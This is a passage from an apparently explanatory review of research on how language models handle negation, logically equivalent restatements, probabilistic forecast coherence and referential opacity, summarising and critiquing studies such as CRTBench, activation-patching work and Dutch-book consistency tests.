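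GPT-4's score of 40 does not mean that it contradicted itself 40% of the time, because leaving out answers also raises the score. Suppose a model correctly picks 9 and then lists only 7 and 8 as incorrect. These answers don't contradict each other, but *R* now contains 9, 10 and 11, and the inconsistency is 0.5. The list of incorrect answers is usually longer than the list of correct ones, so there is more to leave out. The weaker models also often gave no usable answer, and two empty lists get the maximum score. Some of the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 therefore reflects failures to follow instructions.

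Ahn and Yin link the problem to negation because models with higher inconsistency scores also made more errors on CondaQA, a reading test about negation (a correlation of 0.67). With only six models, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven. Their experiments with GPT-4 give more direct evidence. Its inconsistency fell when they added a sentence to the prompt stating that incorrect options are the ones that differ from the correct ones. Including the reasoning behind each candidate answer also reduced the inconsistency. GPT-4 could presumably define "incorrect" without the added sentence, so it seems to fail at applying the definition.

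GPT-4's answers to the reversed question were still informative. When Ahn and Yin accepted an answer only if the model marked it as correct under both prompts, GPT-4's accuracy on one set was 82.0%, compared with 79.5% for a majority vote over repeated attempts. The same method barely improved Llama 3's accuracy.

The negation in "incorrect" is a prefix, and results for prefixes may not apply to "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix or with "not".

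### How "not" changes the prediction

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the open models to see how negation changes the answer when the models handle it correctly. A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers and keeps a long list of numbers, called its internal state, for each token. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and neurons then transform the state at each token separately. The model predicts the next token from its state at the last token of the prompt.

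To trace the route of the information, the team ran a model on both versions of a question. They then replaced one part of its activity on the negated question with the matching part from the original, and measured how far the prediction moved back towards the original answer. This technique is called activation patching. In Gemma 3 12B, "What is not the capital of Spain?" appears to work as follows:

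1. In layers 8 to 11, information about "not" reaches the words that specify the kind of answer, "the capital of".
2. In layers 22 to 25, it travels from those and other words to the last token. The direct route from "not" to the last token has very little effect.
3. The state at the last token shifts in roughly the same direction whatever the question is about. The team calls this shift the negation signal.
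4. Attention heads that normally draw on "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" draw on it less.
5. Other heads strengthen the information that the answer should be a city.
6. A small group of neurons tilts the prediction towards a particular city, such as Paris.

The evidence for the negation signal is that its direction hardly varies between questions (an average cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical directions). When the team subtracted the average shift at layer 25, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases. The signal is therefore closer to a general push away from the usual answer, and it doesn't specify the new one, which later layers produce.

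The neurons in step 6 tend to favour the same few candidates regardless of which answer the question rules out, so the model has no reliable step for identifying "Madrid" as the answer to exclude and picking something else. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human comprehension in which people first represent the positive statement and then use it to work out what to reject. They acknowledge that later research found the human process to be less orderly than those accounts suggest.

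These neurons make an alternative more likely relative to the original answer mainly by suppressing the original, so it is only partly accurate to say they promote the alternative. When the team doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 of them, the original answer typically became almost 4,000 times less likely, and the alternative also became about three times less likely.

The account also fits some models better than others. Removing the signal at one fixed layer per model raised the share of original answers from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. It made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B, although the fixed layer was not the most effective one for that model.

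### Too weak, or overridden?

When Gemma 3 12B wrongly repeated its answer, the same internal changes occurred as in successful cases, but they were smaller. For example, one head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model corrects its answer in the right direction but not always far enough.

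They tested this by strengthening the correction in cases where the model had repeated its original answer. The model then stopped giving that answer in 42% of these cases, so weak correction explains many of the failures but probably not all. They also checked whether the heads that retrieve the original answer had supported it more strongly in the failures, which would have explained why confident answers are harder to change. They found no sign of this in any of the four models.

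Zhou and colleagues tested models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___" and the same sentence with "not". For each pair, they compared the models' scores for two possible answers, such as "frog" and "dog". The six pretrained models, with about 7 billion parameters each, preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

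The team also measured sensitivity, which is how often "not" moves the odds towards the right answer by any amount. If a model favours "frog" over "dog" by 20 to 1 in the positive sentence and by 2 to 1 in the negated one, it is sensitive to the negation but still wrong. All six models were sensitive in 95% to 98% of pairs. This is a weak test, but the results rule out the idea that these models simply ignore "not".

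Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words that commonly go with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the negation. When the team stopped these heads from drawing on the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model, to between 64% and 69%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8%.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. Across published versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then partly recovered. Accuracy close to 50% in the finished model is therefore more likely to come from two processes pushing its answers in opposite directions than from guessing.

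The process that handles negation correctly also starts early. By layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could use the state at "amphibian" to tell almost perfectly whether "not" came before it. This is easier than telling whether a negated statement is true. Around layer 14, attention heads pass on something like the meaning of the whole negated phrase. They promote "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia".

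Zhou and colleagues call this construction, as opposed to suppression, in which the model only pushes down the words that "not" rules out. They found signs of construction in over 80% of examples and of suppression in over 30%, and concluded that construction matters more. However, their test was lenient. They used another language model to check the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers, and one related word was enough to count as a sign.

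Both studies find that information about "not" first reaches other words in the prompt and then, in the middle layers, the position where the model forms its answer. They also find that the model pushes the original answer down and alternatives up, even when its final answer is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortcut that overrides a separate, sound process, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong candidate. The two explanations are compatible, since a strong shortcut towards "Madrid" could make the correction too weak. Disabling the later heads still left about a third of the negated prompts answered incorrectly, and strengthening the correction still left more than half of the repeated answers in place.

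Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. "Not a gas" leaves few natural alternatives, so a model can represent it as "solid or liquid". "Not the capital of Spain" leaves almost everything open, so a model can represent little more than "some other city". The models also differed. Zhou and colleagues studied pretrained models, while Yoon and colleagues studied instruction-tuned ones.

### Training a stronger correction

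If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues designed a method that demands a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let *o* be the model's logits for the original question and *n* its logits for the negated one. The training target exaggerates the change that negation already causes:

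target = *o* + *β* × (*n* − *o*), with *β* ≥ 1

When *β* is 1, the target is the model's current response to the negated question. The method picks the smallest *β* at which another answer leads the original answer by at least as much as the original answer initially led the runner-up.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, a margin of 4. On the negated question, "Madrid" drops to 8 and "Paris" rises to 7, so "Madrid" still scores higher. Each unit of *β* moves the gap from its original value by 3 points in favour of "Paris". For "Paris" to lead by 4, *β* must be about 2.7, which makes the target scores 8.7 for "Paris" and 4.7 for "Madrid". A larger original margin would require a larger reversal. A second part of the training penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

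The team trained Gemma 3 12B on one benchmark, PopQA, and tested it on the other five. They compared their method with three standard ones, which were supervised fine-tuning on a specified alternative answer; unlikelihood training, which penalises the original answer; and direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer an alternative over the original. Variety is the share of answers other than the most common one.

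| Training | Answer changed after negation | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Confidence-adaptive | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The standard methods changed slightly more answers, but supervised fine-tuning left the model relying on a few stock alternatives, and the other two methods often produced answers of the wrong kind. The confidence-adaptive method avoided both problems and barely affected general ability, with the average score on four other benchmarks falling from 78.0% to 77.7%.

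Training helped less in the hardest cases, where the original answer was also the one the model tends to give to negated questions. Yoon and colleagues report that the share of changed answers rose from 34.2% to 40.2% in these cases and from 53.2% to 67.1% in all others. Both figures after training are well below the 85.0% in the table and the 96.6% they report for PopQA, and it is not clear how to reconcile the two sets of results.

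A changed answer may also be wrong, because the scoring ignored whether the new answer was true. If a person has two occupations and the model names the second when asked what the person's occupation is not, the wrong answer counts as a success. The training and test questions also have the same unusual form, so the model may have learned to give a different answer to such questions without getting better at handling "not" in ordinary sentences.

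## Are logically equivalent restatements answered alike?

A model that answers two logically equivalent questions differently may only have missed the inference that connects them, so it matters which kinds of restatement change its answers. Gu and Chen tried to separate these kinds in CRTBench, their benchmark that contains the questions about rain and cats. They ran it on five models in April 2026.

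### Five versions of each question

CRTBench has 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question and four restatements. Seven kinds of reasoning, such as syllogisms, chains of inferences and fallacies, contribute 50 families each. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". In the rain family, every version also includes the fact that it is raining:

| Version | Rule | Question | Right answer |
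|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | same as base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive | same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

In some families, the restatement instead rewrites a quantifier such as "all" or "some", or applies De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B".

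A family counts as correct only if the model answers all five versions correctly. "High reasoning" marks runs with the model's reasoning mode set to high.

| Model | Base questions right | Whole families right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
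| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The last four columns seem to show the share of restatements whose answer agreed with the answer to the base question (or reversed it, for the negation flip), which would make them a direct measure of consistency. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which a model got both the base question and the restatement right. That can't be correct, because GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scores 95.4% on double negation but only 92.9% on the base questions, and both figures cover all 350 families.

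### What the 60.3% measures

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The need to get five answers right explains little of this gap, because a model with 98.9% accuracy on every version and independent errors would get about 95% of families right.

Most of the gap comes from two restatements that GPT-5.4-mini found hard. If its errors on the four restatements were independent, the share of families with no disagreement would be the product of the four rates:

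0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

That is close to the actual 60.3%. The same multiplication gives 85% for GPT-5.4 and 95% for o4-mini, again slightly below their actual scores. The family score therefore provides almost no information beyond the separate rates.

The base questions are also the easiest version, so 98.9% overstates the model's overall accuracy. Judging by the separate rates, GPT-5.4-mini answered roughly 90% of all 1,750 questions correctly. It made a moderate number of errors, mostly on contrapositives and double negations, but these caused many families to fail under the strict scoring.

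Those errors are still inconsistencies. GPT-5.4-mini's answers to the base question and its contrapositive disagreed in about 80 of the 290 families that included a contrapositive.

De Morgan restatements are logical, yet every model except Claude Sonnet 4 (96%) was perfectly consistent on all 50 of them. This complicates Gu and Chen's conclusion that logical restatements cause inconsistency and surface ones don't. GPT-5.4's failures without reasoning are also concentrated in nested negations like the one about cats, which account for 25 of its 47 failed families.

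### Do the labels fit?

Gu and Chen checked the families by hand, but some of their published examples don't match their labels. None of the three examples labelled "passive" is the passive form of its base question. "The ground is wet" has no passive, and "Is the ground made wet?" asks about a cause as well as a state. The "passive" version of the cat question asks whether the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate. The high scores on these light paraphrases fit the earlier evidence that strong models usually handle light paraphrases well, but they don't show how models handle the passive voice.

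The contrapositive label covers at least two kinds of restatement. The rain family and a similar one about dogs and mammals replace a rule with its contrapositive. The cat family has no rule to replace, and its "contrapositive" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", which is closer to a double negation. The 72.4% figure combines both kinds in unknown proportions.

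Replacing a rule with its contrapositive changes the inference a model has to make, even though the two are logically equivalent. Given "if A, then B" and A, the model can infer B by modus ponens. Given "if not B, then not A" and A, it has to use modus tollens to infer "not not B", then recognize that this means B.

The double negations have a different problem. English speakers often use "Is it not the case that...?" to invite agreement, so someone who asks "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" may suspect that the ground is dry. If the ground is wet, the right reply to that suspicion is "No". The capital letters in CRTBench discourage this reading but don't rule it out.

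*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as from "must be at the party" to "will probably be at the party", and asked about the conclusion in several ways. Accuracy averaged 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% when it used the equivalent "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

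Sonnet seems to have consistently read "Is it not correct that...?" as "It's correct, isn't it?", as many people would, so its answers were scored as wrong. The paper suggests instead that the ambiguous wording confuses the models, but a confused model should score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, and 17.5% is far below that.

### More reasoning helps unevenly

Setting GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning to high raised its family score from 60.3% to 85.4% and its consistency on contrapositives from 72.4% to 94.5%. Without the reasoning setting, an instruction to think step by step raised the family score by only 1.4 points. Gu and Chen take this small gain as a sign that the problem lies in the models' capabilities and not in the prompts. But the larger gain from high reasoning shows that the same model is more capable than its direct answers suggest, and it can evidently make the longer inference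 when it works through the steps.

GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% overall both with and without high reasoning, but it failed on different families of problems. High reasoning raised its score from 50% to 94% on nested negation, from 84% to 98% on fallacies and from 86% to 100% on propositional logic, and lowered it from 92% to 20% on quantifiers.

The cause was one repeated wrong answer, "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave it to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with reasoning, and CRTBench counts all of these as errors. With reasoning, the answer was most common on double negations (38 of 50), but the model also gave it to 24 of the 50 base questions. Those 38 errors limit its accuracy across all double negations to at most 89%, so the 95.4% in the table must measure agreement. Without the quantifier families, GPT-5.4's family score would have been 85.7% without reasoning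 and 97.7% with it.

Gu and Chen attribute these answers to excessive caution. Another possible explanation is that some of the questions have no agreed answer. In everyday speech, "All the guests are vegetarians" suggests that there are guests, so "Some guests are vegetarians" follows. In modern logic, the first sentence is true even if there are no guests, so the second does not follow. A model applying modern logic would therefore answer "cannot be determined". The published examples don't include a quantifier family, so it is unclear how many of the 119 answers could be justified this way.

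### Rewriting the rules of a puzzle

CRTBench mostly uses short problems, whereas *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tests models on puzzles that chain several rules together. One puzzle states that Aurora studies cinema. One rule is that anyone who studies cinema or watches classics can appreciate film history, and another is that Aurora contributes to film preservation if she appreciates film history or collects videodisks. The model must then judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain.

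A program keeps the facts and the final question fixed and rewrites the rules in one of three ways:

- Material implication turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B".
- Double negation turns "A" into "it is not the case that not A".
- De Morgan's laws turn "A or B" into "not both not A and not B".

In a fourth, mixed version, the program picks one of the three at random for each step.

The team tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. The models changed 21.1% to 37.5% of their answers between the original puzzles and the mixed version. For all three, this was about 20 points more than the disagreement between repeated runs on the original puzzles. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Listing the equivalence laws in the prompt barely helped. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed version rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

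Liu and colleagues argue that the models fail to recognize logical equivalence, and that the rewritten puzzles are not simply harder. They compare the mixed version with the one that uses only material implication, since both involve awkward rewrites. Between the two versions, 12.5% of o3's answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. They reason that if difficulty caused the changes, most would be from right to wrong.

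This argument doesn't work, because the difference between the two kinds of change always equals the difference in accuracy, which here is 1.7 points. The near-symmetry therefore shows only that the two rewritten versions were about equally hard. It would also appear if both were much harder than the original and the model failed on different puzzles in each. The main result came from comparing original puzzles with rewritten ones. Accuracy fell by as much as 20 points in that comparison, so right answers that became wrong must have outnumbered wrong answers that became right by the same margin.

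Qwen changed 19.2% of its answers between the two rewritten versions, against 2.6% between repeated runs. The form of the rules therefore affected which puzzles it solved, even when the overall difficulty was about the same. These results don't show whether the models can recognize that the versions are equivalent, because no model had to compare two versions side by side.

Some of the rewritten English is also ambiguous. A rule of the form "if A or B, then C" becomes "It is not the case that A or B, or C". The intended meaning is that either A and B are both false, or C is true. But a reader could apply the opening "not" to all three, which in Aurora's case would mean she does *not* contribute to film preservation. A careful reader could often reject this interpretation because it contradicts the stated facts, but the original puzzle doesn't require that extra step.

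Changing the instructions around a question can also produce contradictions. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam gave four models 120 pairs of logically related questions. Contradictions were about twice as common when the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) or the instruction to reason step by step differed between the two questions. Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions in deductive problems but increased them in problems that ask for the best explanation of some evidence. A test of equivalent wordings should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same.

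### The objection from ordinary "if"

Both benchmarks use laws that hold when "if" is the material conditional. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that almost no specialist thinks English "if" works this way. On the material reading, "She will fail if she studies hard" is false only when she studies hard and doesn't fail. "No student will fail if she studies hard" would then mean that every student studies hard and passes, but the English sentence doesn't imply that they all study hard.

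A fair coin gives another reason to doubt the material reading. The probability that it will land heads if flipped is one half, however unlikely a flip is. The matching material conditional becomes more probable as a flip becomes less likely, because it is true whenever there is no flip.

Contraposition can fail when "if" is not the material conditional, as it does for "If it rained, it did not rain hard". Holliday and colleagues asked 29 models from 2023 and 2024 whether the contrapositive follows in such examples, and the models mostly answered no, as people do. The models also mostly rejected the inference from "If the match is struck, it will light" to "If the match is soaked in water and then struck, it will light". A benchmark that scored "if" as the material conditional would count these sensible answers as errors.

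The errors in CRTBench's rain family are still errors even if this objection is right. The model is given the contrapositive as a rule, along with the fact that it is raining, so it can reach the answer by modus tollens without inferring one conditional from the other. Holliday and colleagues list modus tollens, like modus ponens, among the inferences that nobody disputes for simple sentences. The right answer is therefore "yes" in both versions, however one interprets "if".

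Most of the expected answers in Liu and colleagues' puzzles remain correct for a similar reason. An English conditional implies "not A, or B", but the reverse may not hold, so the rewritten rule can carry less information than the original. The puzzles don't require the lost information, because once a fact establishes A, B follows from either version: from "if A, then B" by modus ponens, and from "not A, or B" by ruling out the first option. The ambiguous scope of "not" is a more serious problem for that test than the meaning of "if".

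The objection does weaken the inference from these errors to how finely the model distinguishes meanings. If a conditional and its contrapositive can differ in truth value, they don't always share an intension, so a model that tracked intensions perfectly could represent the two rules differently. It should still answer "yes" to both questions about the ground, but failing to do so would be an error of inference, not evidence that it divides contents more finely than possible worlds do. Double negations and De Morgan restatements are better evidence on that point, provided the question is clear, because they don't depend on the meaning of "if".

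### "Might not" and "not must"

Holliday and colleagues also found an inconsistency that needs no conditional at all. They asked models about three inferences, which the following examples illustrate:

1. Fido might not be in the garden. Therefore, it's not the case that Fido must be in the garden.
2. Fido is either inside or must be in the garden. It's *not the case that he must* be in the garden. Therefore, he is inside.
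3. Fido is either inside or must be in the garden. He *might not* be in the garden. Therefore, he is inside.

GPT-4 models accepted the first two inferences and rejected the third. These answers are contradictory, because anyone who accepts the first inference can turn the premises of the third into those of the second. People tend to reject the second and the third. If we don't know where Fido is, he might not be in the garden, but he might not be inside either.

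The models probably accepted the second inference because it looks like the familiar valid form "A or B; not B; therefore A", and rejected the third because replacing "not must" with "might not" removes the resemblance. They did so even though they accepted that "might not" implies "not must". Instructing the models to reason step by step didn't remove the contradiction. When the team asked leading models about all three inferences in one conversation, the answers were still often inconsistent, and how often depended on the order of the questions.

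This is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than the contrapositives in CRTBench, since replacing "might not" with "not must" is a small step that the models accepted when asked directly. However, the models are old, and the strongest one in the study's basic tests, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024. Small changes to the question itself also made little difference. When the team replaced "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" in questions about one common fallacy, the models' rates of answering "yes" correlated at over 0.9 with the original rates.

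### Probabilities as betting prices

Unlike yes-or-no answers, probabilities can be slightly or badly inconsistent. Probability theory assigns them to intensions, the sets of possible worlds in which sentences are true, so two sentences with the same intension must have the same probability. Exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true in each world, so their probabilities must add up to 1.

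Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used such rules to test models that predict events. They treat the forecasts as betting prices. If the forecasts contradict each other, a trader can place a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. They measure the inconsistency as the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

A bookmaker who never changed a bad price could lose an unlimited amount, so the measure assumes one whose prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a statement from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b*/*a*) if the statement turns out true and ln[(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)] if it turns out false. (A negative result is a loss.)

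Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to P and 0.5 to not-P, a total of 120%. The 0.5 for not-P implies 0.5 for P, so P effectively has two prices, 0.7 and 0.5. The trader moves both to a single value *q*, and gets the best guaranteed profit by choosing *q* so that the profit is the same either way:

*q* = √(0.7 × 0.5) / [√(0.7 × 0.5) + √(0.3 × 0.5)] ≈ 0.604

- If P happens, the profit is ln(0.604/0.7) + ln(0.604/0.5) ≈ −0.147 + 0.190 = 0.043.
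- If P doesn't happen, it is ln(0.396/0.3) + ln(0.396/0.5) ≈ 0.277 − 0.234 = 0.043.

The implied probability of P is therefore about 0.60, and the violation is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the violation is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the violation for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their violation is 0.057.

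### How often forecasts contradict each other

The team tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, and asked each question separately. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles. The table gives the share of checks that o1-mini failed.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
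| Paraphrase | two wordings get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 27% | 18% |
| And | "P and Q" is no more likely than P or than Q, and not too unlikely | 24% | 23% |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as P and as Q, and not too likely | 48% | 48% |
| Conditional | P, times Q given P, equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

o1-mini failed the paraphrase check almost as often as the negation check. The two checks are directly comparable, because they use the same formula once the probability of not-P has become an implied probability of P. Negating a question thus seems to have disturbed the forecasts little more than rewording it did, which points to general instability and not to a special difficulty with "not". Some of that instability may be random, since the threshold allows only for small differences between runs. The consequence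 and "and" checks are easier to pass because they set limits and don't require exact equality.

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. Across forecasters, the overall violation had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. For the negation check alone, the correlation on news questions was −0.36, so forecasters that were more consistent on that check were, if anything, less accurate. A forecaster that always answered 50% would pass the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its forecasts would give no information about the outcomes.

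The team also tried to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by moving them to the consistent values that the trader would choose. This improved consistency on the checks it targeted, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

### Newer forecasters

Training a model to forecast doesn't necessarily make it more consistent under negation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) repeated seven of these checks on Qwen3-8B before and after this training. The average violation fell from 0.030 to 0.020 on the paraphrase check and from 0.016 to 0.004 on the "and" check. On the negation check, it rose from 0.043 (the same as in the example with 0.7 and 0.5) to 0.063.

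Large violations also appear in a much stronger system. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, on questions from May to July 2026. For forecasts of a question and its negation, the average squared error was 0.047, equivalent to their total missing 100% by about 22 percentage points. For questions with three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, the equivalent gap was about 47 points.

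Some of this inconsistency comes from randomness. Averaging ten runs per question removed 42% of the violations on totals and 53% of those on ordering, such as giving a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. The searches may account for more, because the system researched each question separately and could find different articles for P and for not-P. Each forecast might be reasonable given its articles, in which case the inconsistency would not come from the model misunderstanding a question.

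Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to look at all the related forecasts together, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them. This cut the negation error by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The Brier score improved by only 2.7% without the reasoning, and by 2.8% when the numbers were made consistent by arithmetic alone. So much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from comparing the reasons behind the forecasts, which the repair of GPT-4o-mini's forecasts in 2024 didn't do.

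*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026) reports a test of 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit.) Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 such events. The model got the same data for every event, so differing evidence could not explain inconsistent estimates.

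Their measure also uses guaranteed profit, but with fixed prices and a cap on the total bet. The score is the smallest amount by which each forecast must be allowed to move for the set to become coherent. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.1, because they could move to 0.6 and 0.4. The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model by OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

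Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail. Randomness explains little of its remaining incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Its forecasts were less coherent when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". They were also less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, which creates more ways for forecasts to conflict.

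Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. The model could evidently produce coherent probabilities from these data, but didn't when asked each question separately. This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two similar checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Its checks compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of the same event, and a model that considers those outcomes together can make their probabilities consistent.

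## Do models notice when swapping names for the same thing changes the meaning?

Tests with paraphrases and logical equivalents catch models that answer differently when two sentences mean the same. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat two sentences as equivalent when they are not. Belief reports invite this mistake. In the Superman comics, Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman, so the first of these sentences can be true while the second is false:

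- Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero.
- Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent is a hero.

In most sentences, swapping two names for the same thing doesn't change whether the sentence is true. If Superman is in Metropolis, so is Clark Kent. But the swap can make a difference after "Lois Lane believes that ...", because Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent. Philosophers call such a frame referentially opaque. A model that tracked only whom each name refers to would get the Metropolis example right, but it would wrongly infer that Lois believes about Clark Kent whatever she believes about Superman.

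In the negation tests, one visible word changed the right answer, but the names here don't show whether swapping them changes the meaning. That depends on the verb and on what Lois knows, since she would stop believing different things about Clark and Superman if she learned they were the same man.

### What a learner could work out from text

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models represent opacity. They started from a mathematical result in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, where Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a system could learn from text alone.

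Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They claimed that a system trained on all the Java code on GitHub would still not learn what any program does when it runs. One reply is that code contains unit tests, such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers write assertions that they expect to pass, so these lines carry information about the values of the expressions. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

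Merrill and colleagues idealised such lines as an assertion oracle, a device that always correctly answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Let ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ be the value of expression *e* in context *κ*, where the context is the text on either side of it. Then:

oracle(*e*, *e*′ | *κ*) = 1 if ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ⟦*e*′ | *κ*⟧, and 0 otherwise

A learner may consult the oracle while it builds a representation of each expression. A second program must then decide whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, using only the context and the two representations. If the second program is always right, the learner has *emulated* the language's meaning.

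Whether it can work depends on how much values vary with context. A language is strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs as it has on its own. Sums of whole numbers are strongly transparent, because "2 + 6" equals 8 in any longer sum. Python is not, because `x` can be 2 in one program and 5 in another.

Any strongly transparent language can be emulated, and the proof gives a procedure for doing so. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each one equals the target expression, and stores the position of the first match. If "4" is the first string in the order with its value, then "4", "2+2" and "1+3" all get the position of "4". Two expressions therefore get the same number exactly when they have the same value. Since values never change with context in such a language, the number correctly represents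 the expression's value in every context.

Without strong transparency, the task can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues imagine programs that check whether a number *n* is less than a hidden number *M*. The learner has to work out when this check is equivalent to "True", which it always is if *M* is infinite. Suppose the learner tests values of *n* up to 1,000, finds the two equivalent every time, and stops. It would have got the same results if *M* were 1,001, but then the check would fail from *n* = 1,001 onwards. The learner has to stop somewhere, and wherever it does, some larger finite *M* would also fit the results.

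This result applies only when the learner must always be right, for numbers of any size. If *n* can't exceed a million, the learner can find *M* with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for English, but they don't claim to have proved anything about it.

### Why belief reports break transparency

Wu and colleagues proved that a compositional language, one in which a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, can't be strongly transparent if it has opaque frames. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose English is strongly transparent, and let *l* be "Lois Lane believes that" and *r* be "is a hero".

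1. On their own, the two names have the same value: ⟦Superman⟧ = ⟦Clark Kent⟧.
2. By strong transparency, each name keeps that value between *l* and *r*, and *l* and *r* keep their own values whichever name stands between them.
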